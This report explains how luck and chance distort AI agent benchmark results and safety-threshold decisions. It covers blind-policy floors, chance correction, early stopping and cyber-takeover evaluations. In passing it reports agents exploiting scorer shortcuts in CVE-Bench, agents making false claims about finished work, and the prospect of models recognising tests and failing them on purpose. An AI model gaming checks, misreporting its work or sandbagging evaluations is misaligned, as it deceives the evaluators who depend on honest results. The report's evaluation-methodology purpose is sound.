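| Divergent but valid | 15 | Solved the task in a way unlike the reference runs |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Kept reading files long after it needed to |

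Only brute force matches the everyday meaning of luck, and it accounts for 3.7% of all passes. In one case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 made the right edit at step 6 and confirmed it with tests at step 43. It then kept exploring for 57 more steps, using 2.6 million tokens in total on a one-line fix. The run was wasteful, but the fix was not accidental. In another run, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but the run was still classed as Lucky because its route differed from the references. Some of the supposed warning signs are more common in the best runs. For example, loops in which an agent undid its own progress appeared in 48% of Ideal passes and 18% of Lucky ones.

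The Lucky label therefore marks a disorderly or unusual process, and an agent whose run gets it may still be likely to pass again. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77% of its runs and GPT-4o only 35%, yet 18.7% of Claude's passes were Lucky, compared with 4.1% of GPT-4o's. Across the eight models, higher pass rates were only weakly associated with lower Lucky shares (rank correlation 0.26), and with so few models that could be chance. The quality of passing runs also did not fall as tasks got harder (the correlation was zero).

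One task from the scikit-learn project had six Lucky passes, all from Claude Opus 4.6 and all of the minimal, unverified kind. That model averaged about five runs per task, so it must have passed this one on most or all of its attempts, by the same short route each time. That makes the result repeatable, even though the method was careless.

However, the score that Sahoo and colleagues tuned on the pilot set ranks a passing run above a failing one 77% of the time, so disorderly runs do fail more often. The published counts suggest that runs with a process as weak as that of a Lucky pass succeeded perhaps a third of the time, compared with 63% for all runs. But this comparison mixes models and tasks, and an agent that struggles with a task may be both disorderly and likely to fail.

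Sahoo and colleagues did not directly test whether agents repeat their Lucky passes less often than their orderly ones. Such a test has to compare different combinations of agent and task, because a new run of the same agent on the same task has the same success rate whatever an earlier run looked like. It would check whether combinations with mostly Lucky passes succeed less often in further runs than those with mostly orderly passes. The researchers' released data include about five runs per combination, enough for a rough first answer.

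Running one task's tests on unedited code might explain much of the luck on that task. The task, which involves a bug in Requests, a software library for fetching web pages, accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky passes. GPT-5.3-Codex passed after writing a script to reproduce the bug, without editing the library. GPT-4.1 also passed, after 34 steps without an edit. Unless the logs are incomplete, the tests can pass on unedited code, so an agent that does nothing would pass too.

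## What should be done with a task whose outcome is mostly chance?

Before choosing a remedy, an evaluator has to find out what causes the task's passes and failures. If the tests pass on unedited code, as they seem to for the Requests task, more runs won't help, and someone has to rewrite the tests. Another task with the same pass rate may need only more runs.

### Measuring the task

The measurements build on each other, so the order matters:

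1. Run policies that have no understanding of the task, such as doing nothing, acting at random and repeating each action in turn. Give them the same step limit and scorer as a real agent.
2. Run a weak agent and a strong agent many times each.
3. Set aside the runs that failed because of the infrastructure.
4. Take the success rate of the best blind policy as the chance floor.
5. Calculate the variance between runs, p(1 − p), for each agent.
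6. Compare the two agents' success rates. The gap between them is a rough measure of the slope.

Forty runs per agent give about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 30 percentage points when success rates are near 50%.

Step 3 needs a rule that doesn't depend on the score. If an evaluator discards only failures that look odd, the success rate will go up. Sediqin and colleagues use a fixed rule, based on how the run ended, the transcript text and the usage counters, to exclude runs in which the credit ran out, the sandbox crashed or the agent made no tool calls. Some crashes are harder to classify, because an agent's choice of method can exhaust the container's memory. If one agent loses many more runs to crashes than another, the crashes may not be random.

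The five tasks below are invented. Each agent made 40 attempts at each task, and the table counts passes among the runs that finished.

| Task | Best blind policy | Weak agent | Strong agent | Crashed runs (weak / strong) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt | 45% (random play) | 19 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 0 / 0 | Redesign, or a tighter step limit |
| Bug repair | 0% | 8 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 0 / 0 | More runs |
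| Corridor | 100% (one key repeated) | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0 / 0 | Redesign |
| Web form | 0% | 14 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 12 / 12 | Fix the servers and rerun |
| Locked vault | 0% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 / 0 | Check that it is solvable, then keep it |

Without step 3, Web form would look like Bug repair. Counting Web form's crashes as failures gives pass rates of 35% and 70%, and an evaluator might add more runs even though the servers are at fault. Without the repeated-key policy in step 1, Corridor would look like an easy but legitimate task.

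The outcome of Treasure hunt may be mostly chance, but there are too few runs to tell. The gap between the agents is 5 points, with a 95% interval from −17 to +27, so the task could still help distinguish agents by skill. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 190 runs per agent.

### What each remedy costs

The best remedy for a task with a shortcut is to redesign it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two such repairs to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in web applications. In one kind of attack, attackers use a SLEEP command to make a database pause and infer information from the delay. The scorer only checked whether the command appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Mock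 attacks that kept passing revealed the second flaw. Agents were supposed to trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points.

Redesigning a task takes expert time and may invalidate old results. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show when this happens. A change to the tasks or the agent's environment means that everyone has to rerun the tasks, a change to the scorer means regrading saved output, and a change to the documentation leaves old results valid. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.96).

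A tighter step limit lowers the floor without rewriting the task. If Treasure hunt allows 60 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, its floor is 45%. A limit of ten attempts would cut it to just under 10%. But the limit also stops agents that need those steps to explore carefully. According to *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, evaluations with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially the newest ones. Scoring efficiency, as ARC-AGI-3 does, discourages blind search without such a tight limit.

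The bug repair task works as it is, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise. The strong agent's 70% has a standard error of 7 points, and halving that takes 160 runs in total. An evaluator who cares about performance on similar tasks outside the benchmark may do better to spend the money on new tasks.

Giving a task less weight keeps it in the benchmark but limits the noise it adds. To separate two agents as clearly as possible, each task's weight should be proportional to the gap between the agents' success rates on that task, divided by the sum of their variances. Bug repair would then count about 13 times as much as Treasure hunt. But readers could no longer interpret the total as the share of tasks passed, and weights fitted to two agents may not suit a third. Treasure hunt's weight is also very uncertain, because the gap in success rates used to calculate it is smaller than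 its standard error.

It makes sense to remove a task that can't be repaired or no longer measures anything. The Terminal-Bench maintainers removed eight tasks from version 4.0. Two were too easy for every current model, two triggered refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. They repaired another 19. Removing faulty tasks also changes scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that dropping the tasks flagged in an audit raised the average score on all five agent benchmarks it checked.

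If one blind model can't pass a set of tasks, a better one still might. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter that removed legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5, seeing only the answer options, got 20% of the remaining questions right. GPT-5.6, also without seeing the questions, got 52% of them right.

The locked vault task needs proof that it can be solved. Zhu and colleagues recommend an oracle solver, a program that carries out a known solution from start to finish. If the solver fails, the environment or the scorer is broken. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because the live websites they used had changed.

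If the solver succeeds, the task should stay. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes questions that every model answers correctly but keeps those that every model gets wrong, because later models may solve them. Exam boards can be stricter because students' ability stays about the same from one year to the next, while agents will probably be much stronger next year. Under the rules in *Automated item evaluation* (2026), a question is dropped immediately if fewer than 3% of test-takers get it right.

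### Correcting a score for chance

An evaluator who has to keep a task with a high floor can adjust its score. If the success rate is p and the floor is g, the chance-corrected score is

(p − g) / (1 − g)

The corrected score is 0 for an agent at the floor and 1 for an agent that always passes. The formula assumes that an agent knows the solution on a share s of its attempts and guesses on the rest. Then p = s + (1 − s)g, and solving for s gives this score.

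The correction for guessing comes from multiple-choice exams. With k options per question, it amounts to giving one point for a right answer and subtracting 1/(k − 1) of a point for a wrong one. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, scores language models this way. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, corrects each question separately because the number of options varies.

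Correcting for chance divides everything by 1 − g, including the standard error, so it doesn't remove noise. On Treasure hunt, the corrected scores are 5% for the weak agent and 14% for the strong one. The strong agent's score is nearly three times as high, but the 9-point difference has a standard error of 20 points.

When the floor is very high, a small error in measuring it can change the corrected value a lot. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) applies the formula to a measure of how similarly an agent acts when it gets the same task in two languages. In one case the floor was 0.947, and raising that estimate by 0.005 would have changed the corrected value from +0.046 to −0.055.

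The assumption behind the formula fails when agents explore, because exploration can give an agent part of the solution. Suppose a door has 100 possible codes and a clue lets an agent rule out 20 of them. The agent tries the other 80 in random order without repeats, while a blind policy does the same with all 100.

| Attempts allowed | Floor | Agent's success rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
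| 20 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| 50 | 50% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 80 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The agent understands the same amount in every row, but its corrected score ranges from 6% to 100%. If an agent either knew the code or guessed, its corrected score would be the same at every step limit. An evaluator can therefore test whether an agent fits this assumption by running it at two step limits and comparing the corrected scores.

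On Corridor, the floor is 100%, so the formula divides by zero. Even with a floor of 90%, the correction would be misleading, because an agent that doesn't understand the task won't necessarily find the best blind policy. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) normally sets the floor at the accuracy of the best constant answer, but for this reason it leaves scores uncorrected when the answer is a sequence. Models that fail such tasks generally score near zero.

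Agents can also differ in how they guess. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Llama 3.1 8B got 29% of the legal questions right without seeing them. It chose option A for 92% of them, and A was correct for 29%. The paper recommends subtracting the score each model would get from its guessing habit alone.

### Deleting tasks because they vary

It would be a serious mistake to delete Bug repair and keep Corridor to get steadier scores, even though the strong agent's results vary on Bug repair and never on Corridor.

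In the Rasch model, where every task has the same slope and no floor, the information from one run equals the variance between runs. The noisiest tasks, which the agent passes about half the time, therefore give the most information about the agent.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reduces the cost of testing by running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the rankings, although predictions of the full scores were much less reliable. However, the filter can't detect chance. Treasure hunt falls in the middle of the range and would stay in the test, so evaluators have to check the floor before filtering.

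Deleting noisy tasks can hide a real difference between agents. Suppose two agents run a benchmark of 100 tasks, and both always pass the same 40 and always fail another 20. Agent X passes each of the remaining 40 half the time and agent Y passes each 90% of the time, so their average scores are 60% and 76%. Deleting every task on which X had mixed results in five runs would remove nearly all of those 40, and the expected scores would become 66% for X and 68% for Y.

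Deleting these tasks can also make two equally good agents look different. Suppose X and Y both pass tasks in the middle group half the time. X's developer reruns the tasks that X failed and deletes as "flaky" any that it passes on the second attempt, which removes about ten tasks. X keeps all 60 of its original passes and scores 67% on the remaining 90 tasks, while Y scores 61%. The developer might believe that this was only quality control, but it favored X because nobody reran the tasks that X had passed to see whether those were flaky too.

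To avoid this bias, evaluators should write the rule for deleting tasks before they see the scores and apply it to results from agents outside the comparison. If they have to use the same results to delete tasks and to compare agents, they can account for this in the statistics. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) drops 27 of 57 exam subjects because 15 models were nearly indistinguishable on them. It assigns 30% of the permitted error rate to the filtering and 70% to the final ranking, or 1.5% and 3.5% if the total is 5%.

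### False flags

Ten runs give very little information about a single task. Five passes in ten are compatible with any success rate from 24% to 76%, so Bug repair could look like a coin flip for the strong agent, whose measured rate is 70%. Even if a weak agent passes three times in ten and a strong one seven times, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). Treating every task without a significant slope as chance-driven would misclassify many good tasks.

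Testing many tasks for defects can also produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 20 of 500 tasks are defective, and a test catches 80% of the defective tasks but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. On average, it will produce 16 correct flags and 24 false ones.

Repeating the test on fresh runs of only the flagged tasks guards against false flags with the least extra testing. In this example, about 13 of the 16 defective tasks would fail again, along with only one of the 24 sound ones. The runs must be new because the old ones include the bad luck that caused the false flags. The second test also misses some real defects, so about seven of the original 20 defective tasks would go undetected.

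It helps to pool estimates across tasks before flagging any of them. Suppose the strong agent beats the weak one by 30 points on a typical task, and the true gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten runs per agent, the measured gap on a single task has a standard error of about 21 points. If the weak agent comes out 10 points ahead on one task, partial pooling moves the estimated gap from −10 to about +17, with a 9% chance that the true gap is negative. With 40 runs per agent, the same result would give an estimate of +3, and the task would deserve a closer look.

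Pooling assumes that the tasks resemble one another, so it will make a broken task look more normal than it is. This is a reason to keep the evidence from blind policies and oracle solvers separate.

Evaluators should inspect a statistically flagged task before deciding whether to delete it. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) flagged questions whose results had low or negative correlations with those on other questions. On a set of maths problems, this method found invalid questions faster than looking for variance in the models' answers did. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the flags were most accurate, the experts confirmed 84% of them and found the other eight questions sound. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least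 ten organisations, far more than most agent benchmarks have.

### Checking whether recorded passes hold up

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, published in October 2026, Sediqin and colleagues checked individual passes in four ways. They reran the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, traced where the answer came from, compared the agent's final claim with the outcome, and compared five runs of the same task. A pass failed the last check if the five runs fell into more than one score band (pass, partial or fail). They applied all four checks to five agents on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and five on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. All five runs were new on Agents' Last Exam, but on Terminal-Bench they included the recorded pass. The table gives totals for each benchmark, and one pass can fail several checks.

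| Check | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed regrading | 34 | 24 |
| Answer not traceable to real work | 31 | 19 |
| False claim by the agent | 7 | 12 |
| Unstable over five runs | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |

At least on Agents' Last Exam, the instability came from the agents' runs, not the grader. Running the grader five times on the same saved output gave the same verdict each time for all 108 tasks in the wider study. Between 18% and 46% of tasks changed band from run to run, depending on the agent.

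Most of the noise came from a few tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks, differences between runs made up 22% of the variance. The median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the tasks that changed band. The model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time.

Failing the stability check is weak evidence against a task and not always strong evidence against a pass, because even an agent that passes nine times in ten often fails at least once in five runs. On the invented tasks, the strong agent would fail the check 83% of the time on Bug repair and 94% of the time on Treasure hunt, but would pass it on Corridor. The check detects noise whether or not that noise hides skill. The other three checks are better at showing whether a pass was legitimate, although the checks on answers and claims depend partly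 on a language model's judgement.

Sonnet's unstable share was 25% in the first round of testing and 46% in the second. Luck alone would not usually produce a gap that large, so conditions may also have changed between the rounds. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures instead of choosing the better one.

### When to stop running

Running every task a fixed number of times wastes money on tasks whose results are already clear. Evaluators can instead stop after a few identical results, which AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to the institute's Inspect testing software, lists as a common use of early stopping. Done carelessly, this distorts the scores. Suppose an agent passes a task 20% of the time, and the evaluator stops after three runs if they all agree and otherwise completes ten. The agent fails all three about half the time and gets a zero, which lowers its average recorded success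 rate to 13%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduced a more careful method, optstop, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. After each batch of runs, optstop updates a hierarchical model and calculates a credible interval for each task and each group of tasks. This is a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability. Optstop stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points, or when extra runs barely narrow it any further. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times as wide to avoid stopping just before a rare success.

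Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions or writing tasks and ten attempts at each. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts, and 59% to 84% in settings where answers were either right or wrong. Scores changed by only 0.6 percentage points on average. But in a separate simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The tool also needs tasks to arrive in random order, and Inspect doesn't shuffle them by default.

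None of the nine settings involved agents, and savings on agent benchmarks could be much smaller. If success rates vary between tasks as much as in the earlier example, with a variance of 0.15, then 50 tasks can't give a 97% interval narrower than about 24 points, however many times the agent runs each task. The interval would never narrow to the 5-point target, so only the second stopping rule could save any runs.

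Optstop also doesn't distinguish noise from chance. It runs a task longest when the success rate is near 50%, so Treasure hunt would get as many runs as the most informative task in the benchmark. An evaluator should test blind policies before turning on optstop. AISI suggests first applying optstop to a finished evaluation, then running it in the background without stopping anything, and only then letting it end runs.

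### What to report

Zhu and colleagues' checklist asks benchmark developers to report statistical significance, comparisons with baselines, and the effect of any flaws they couldn't fix. None of the ten agent benchmarks they assessed met all of their reporting criteria. For tasks that may depend on chance, readers need:

- the floor for each task, the blind policies behind it, and the step limit
- the number of runs and passes for each agent on each task
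- the number of runs excluded for each agent, and the rule for excluding them
- the standard error, and whether it applies to these tasks or to new ones
- the time, memory and processor limits, and the versions of the benchmark and scaffold
- the rule for stopping, if the number of runs was not fixed in advance
- raw scores next to any chance-corrected or weighted ones
- every task changed or removed, the reason, whether the decision came before or after the scores, and the results with and without it

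The results of every run are more useful than any summary of them, because another researcher can use them to apply a different floor, restore a deleted task or recalculate the error without paying for the runs again.

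## How should chance be handled when results decide a safety threshold?

Researchers comparing two agents can publish a standard error and leave open which agent is better. A developer about to release a model, however, has to decide whether it has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Luck in the test can lead the developer to miss a real danger or raise a false alarm, and missing a real danger is usually far worse.

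### Thresholds written in words

Developers mostly define their thresholds by the harm a model could do, not by a test score. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems (OpenAI does not specify how many). A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal.

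The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that can stand in for the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and relies on "analysis and arguments" instead. It must publish a risk report every three to six months with its evaluation results and other evidence. The required contents don't include a minimum number of runs, a rule for choosing between average and best attempts, or a margin of error.

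The resulting judgements are also stated in words, not numbers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the higher weapons threshold. Anthropic did keep a wider safety margin for cyberattacks, but it applied that margin to the filters that block dangerous requests rather than to a score.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains why thresholds are hard to turn into scores. Thresholds can be abstract, and tests can measure only something related to the harm. For example, evaluators can't check whether a model's help would let an amateur build a bioweapon, so they can instead test whether it helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Developers also can't run the tests all the time, so a model may cross a threshold between rounds.

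The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the tests, such as prompts that fail to draw out everything a model can do. Each company decides how large the margin is.

Outside evaluators tend to report numbers, usually averages. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* averages five runs on its harder short hacking challenges and ten on its main network simulation for the newest models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also gives average success rates. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on Irregular's individual network-attack challenges, compared with 94% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored 52% and 51% respectively at avoiding detection.

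### Decisions that don't rest on a score

Rerunning a test can't settle some thresholds, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A set of models meets that threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

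On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as explaining that it based this decision on the pace of progress and the models it expects to build, not on how its current models had performed. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

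The outside evaluator METR (2026) also drew on several kinds of evidence. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, based mainly on one task on training a small language model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

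For a threshold about the pace of progress, variation between runs is probably a minor source of error, and the choice of models and tasks matters more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete takes to double. The estimate fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any one model changes the newer estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Only six tasks in the set take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could not show how far its ability extended beyond them.

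### A threshold as a cut score

A safety threshold that depends on a benchmark works like the pass mark in an exam, which psychometricians call a cut score. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any agent that scores 50% or more. If the standard error is 3 points, an agent with a true score of 48% will reach 50% in about a quarter of tests, and an agent with a true score of 52% will score below 50% just as often.

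The developer can miss fewer dangers by applying safeguards at a lower measured score. The table shows how often agents would trigger the safeguards with the cutoff at 50% and at 45%.

| True score | Line at 50% | Line at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 48% | 25% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 52% | 75% | 99% |
| 55% | 95% | over 99.9% |

With the lower line, an agent exactly at the threshold goes without safeguards only 5% of the time, but most agents at 48% get safeguards that the framework doesn't require.

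The right line depends on how the two mistakes compare. If missing a danger is R times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability that the agent is over the threshold is greater than

1 / (1 + R)

With R at 20, that is 4.8%. An agent that scores 45% has almost exactly this probability of being over the threshold, if all true scores were equally plausible before the test. With R at 3, the line would be at a score of 48%. False alarms have a downside too. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cyber filters block some harmless requests because of their wider margin.

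The margin should use the standard error for new tasks, because a safety threshold concerns what an agent could do in the world, not on one list of tasks. That error was 7.1 points for the 50-task benchmark in the earlier example, so the margin would have to be about 12 points for an agent at the threshold to have only a 5% chance of being missed. Running every task ten times would reduce the margin only to about 9.5 points.

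Selective retesting can undo this protection. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a developer reruns the test only when the result is above it, assuming the first run was a fluke. An agent with a true score of 52% would then end up below the threshold 44% of the time instead of 25%. Retesting only after a low result would have the opposite effect. A rule written in advance that sets the number of runs and how to combine them prevents both.

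Besides random error, a margin should allow for later changes to the model or its scaffold, which the standard error doesn't measure. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who claim a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe need a large margin, because someone may later build a better scaffold for it. The paper's example is GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. It is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is hard to rule out that later modifications could make it dangerous.

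Missed dangers also last for some time. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models an evaluator who runs many tests and takes the most dangerous ability that any of them reveals as a lower bound on how dangerous the system is. The estimate can therefore only be too low, and by how much depends on the sensitivity of the tests. If sensitivity is constant at r, the chance of missing a system that is a distance d past the threshold is

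exp(−r × d)

Suppose distance is measured in model generations and the sensitivity r is 1. The tests would miss a system one generation past the threshold 37% of the time, and a system three generations past it 5% of the time. Doubling the sensitivity would halve the average delay before detection.

### When an attacker can try again

Correcting a score for luck makes sense when the goal is to measure how well an agent understands a task. But the corrected score can badly understate risk when an attacker can keep trying, because a lucky break-in does as much damage as a skilful one.

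Suppose an agent breaks into a system in 5% of attempts and a blind policy does so in 4%. The chance-corrected score is about 1%. Treating that score as the success rate would give a 41% chance of at least one break-in in 50 attempts, but the actual chance is 92%.

The objection is that a simple script trying the same things at random would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, so the agent has added only five percentage points. This is a good argument if the threshold concerns what the model adds to an attacker's abilities, but a poor one if it concerns whether the system is safe. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold is of the first kind. It depends on whether a team with the model could do work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline for such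 a threshold is therefore a person with older tools, not a random policy, and the evaluator should compare success rates over as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

Retrying helps an attacker less if failures raise the alarm. If defenders notice a share d of failed attempts and then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of succeeding first is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

where p is the success rate per attempt. With p at 5%, the attacker eventually succeeds 84% of the time if defenders notice 1% of failures, but only 21% of the time if they notice 20%. AISI's early network simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Their results are therefore a better guide to attacks on poorly watched networks.

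Whether to use the average or the best attempt depends on the threshold. The best attempt suits a threshold about stealing data from any of a thousand careless companies, but if the threshold is about an AI system that would have to sabotage its own developer's research without anyone noticing, the success rate on the first try is a better fit.

### How many failures show that an ability is absent?

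A developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to show that the model lacks a particular capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the usual argument. Evaluators choose tasks that measure parts of the capability, use the results to estimate the probability that the model can solve each task, and combine these estimates into a probability that it has the capability.

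An agent that fails every trial may still be able to succeed. After ten failures in ten trials, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, the 95% upper bound from the exact version of the rule of three. The table gives this bound for longer series, along with the chance that an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once if the true rate equaled the bound.

| Failures without a success | Highest rate that still fits | Chance of success in 100 tries |
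|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If an attack fails 299 times in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. Even then, an attacker with 100 tries might well succeed. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator needs about 5,840 failures in a row.

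Spreading the runs over many tasks doesn't necessarily help. If an agent fails all ten runs on each of ten interchangeable tasks, the hundred failures put the upper bound on its success rate below 3%. But if only one of the tasks resembles the real danger, only its ten runs count, and the bound rises to 26%.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the agent succeeds at least as often as some safety limit, p₀, and ask when the results are strong enough to reject that assumption. They provide exact tests for small samples and show how likely each test is to reach a conclusion. They applied these methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few runs to support the accompanying policy claims.

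If a test requires the agent to fail every run, a single success prevents the evaluator from declaring the ability absent, even when the agent's true success rate is well below p₀. If p₀ is 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, the agent has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 runs. A test that tolerates one success needs 473 runs but gives the right answer for this agent 92% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which checks the results as they come in and stops when they are clear. It needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the ability is absent. That saving must be relative to fixed tests longer than 299 runs. If an agent has a 1% success rate, a rule that declares the ability absent after n straight failures will be wrong at least 0.99^n of the time, so it can't stop before run 299 and keep its error rate to 5%.

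The paper also covers evaluations of several capabilities at once. If an evaluator makes ten separate claims of absence, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher than 5%. Dividing the 5% by ten (the Bonferroni correction) solves this, but raises the number of failures needed for each capability from 299 to 528. The correction is unnecessary if the only decision is whether to release the model and the developer releases it only when all ten tests find nothing. A model with a dangerous ability would then be released only if the test for that ability missed it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

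These bounds hold only under the test's conditions. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on two simulated networks, found that giving agents 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and an attacker needs no technical skill to spend more tokens. Anthropic's policy also raises the possibility that AI will increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a model recognises a test and deliberately fails it, 3,000 failures would not bound what it could do elsewhere.

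### Three successes in ten, then six

AISI's tests on one simulated network show what a handful of long runs can establish. The network, called The Last Ones, belongs to an imaginary company. A full takeover involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

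The counts alone, three successes in ten attempts and then six in ten, don't show that the later checkpoint was better. Under Fisher's exact test, two equally able checkpoints would produce a difference at least this large 37% of the time. The first result is compatible with success rates from 7% to 65%, and the second with rates from 26% to 88%. Each checkpoint would need about 42 attempts for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

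Average progress adds information because it also uses the runs that did not finish the attack. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in the April test, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If only finished attacks counted, the comparison would be three successes in ten runs against none in ten, and that difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

The averages are also noisy. If three of Mythos Preview's ten runs reached step 32 and the average was 22, the other seven averaged 17.7, and the standard deviation between runs was at least 6.9 steps. Its six-step lead over Opus 4.6 would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation between Opus 4.6's runs was below about 5.8 steps.

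Results from other models are stronger evidence of skill. AISI's paper covered seven models released up to February 2026, and their best single run stopped at step 22, the same as Mythos Preview's average. Six earlier models made a total of 40 attempts with the full 100 million tokens, and none finished. Mythos Preview's three finishes in ten attempts are therefore very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.006), although some of the 40 attempts were by much weaker models.

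Results from a second network add a little evidence that the later checkpoint is better. The first checkpoint could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, while the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The later checkpoint did better on both networks, but neither result would be convincing alone. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first checkpoint, but so few runs can't show that the two models are equally good.

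The difference between three and six successes may not matter for a safety threshold, because either count is enough to reject the claim that the model can't take over a small, weakly defended network.

### Estimating a success nobody has seen

If no run has completed the task, partial progress might indicate how often runs would succeed. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate success rates too low to measure directly.

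The milestone method splits a task into stages, measures the success rate on each stage, and multiplies the rates. If an agent passes each of nine stages 60% of the time, the estimate for the whole task is 0.6⁹, or about 1%. Ten runs of each stage are enough for a rough estimate, whereas ten runs of the whole task would probably all fail.

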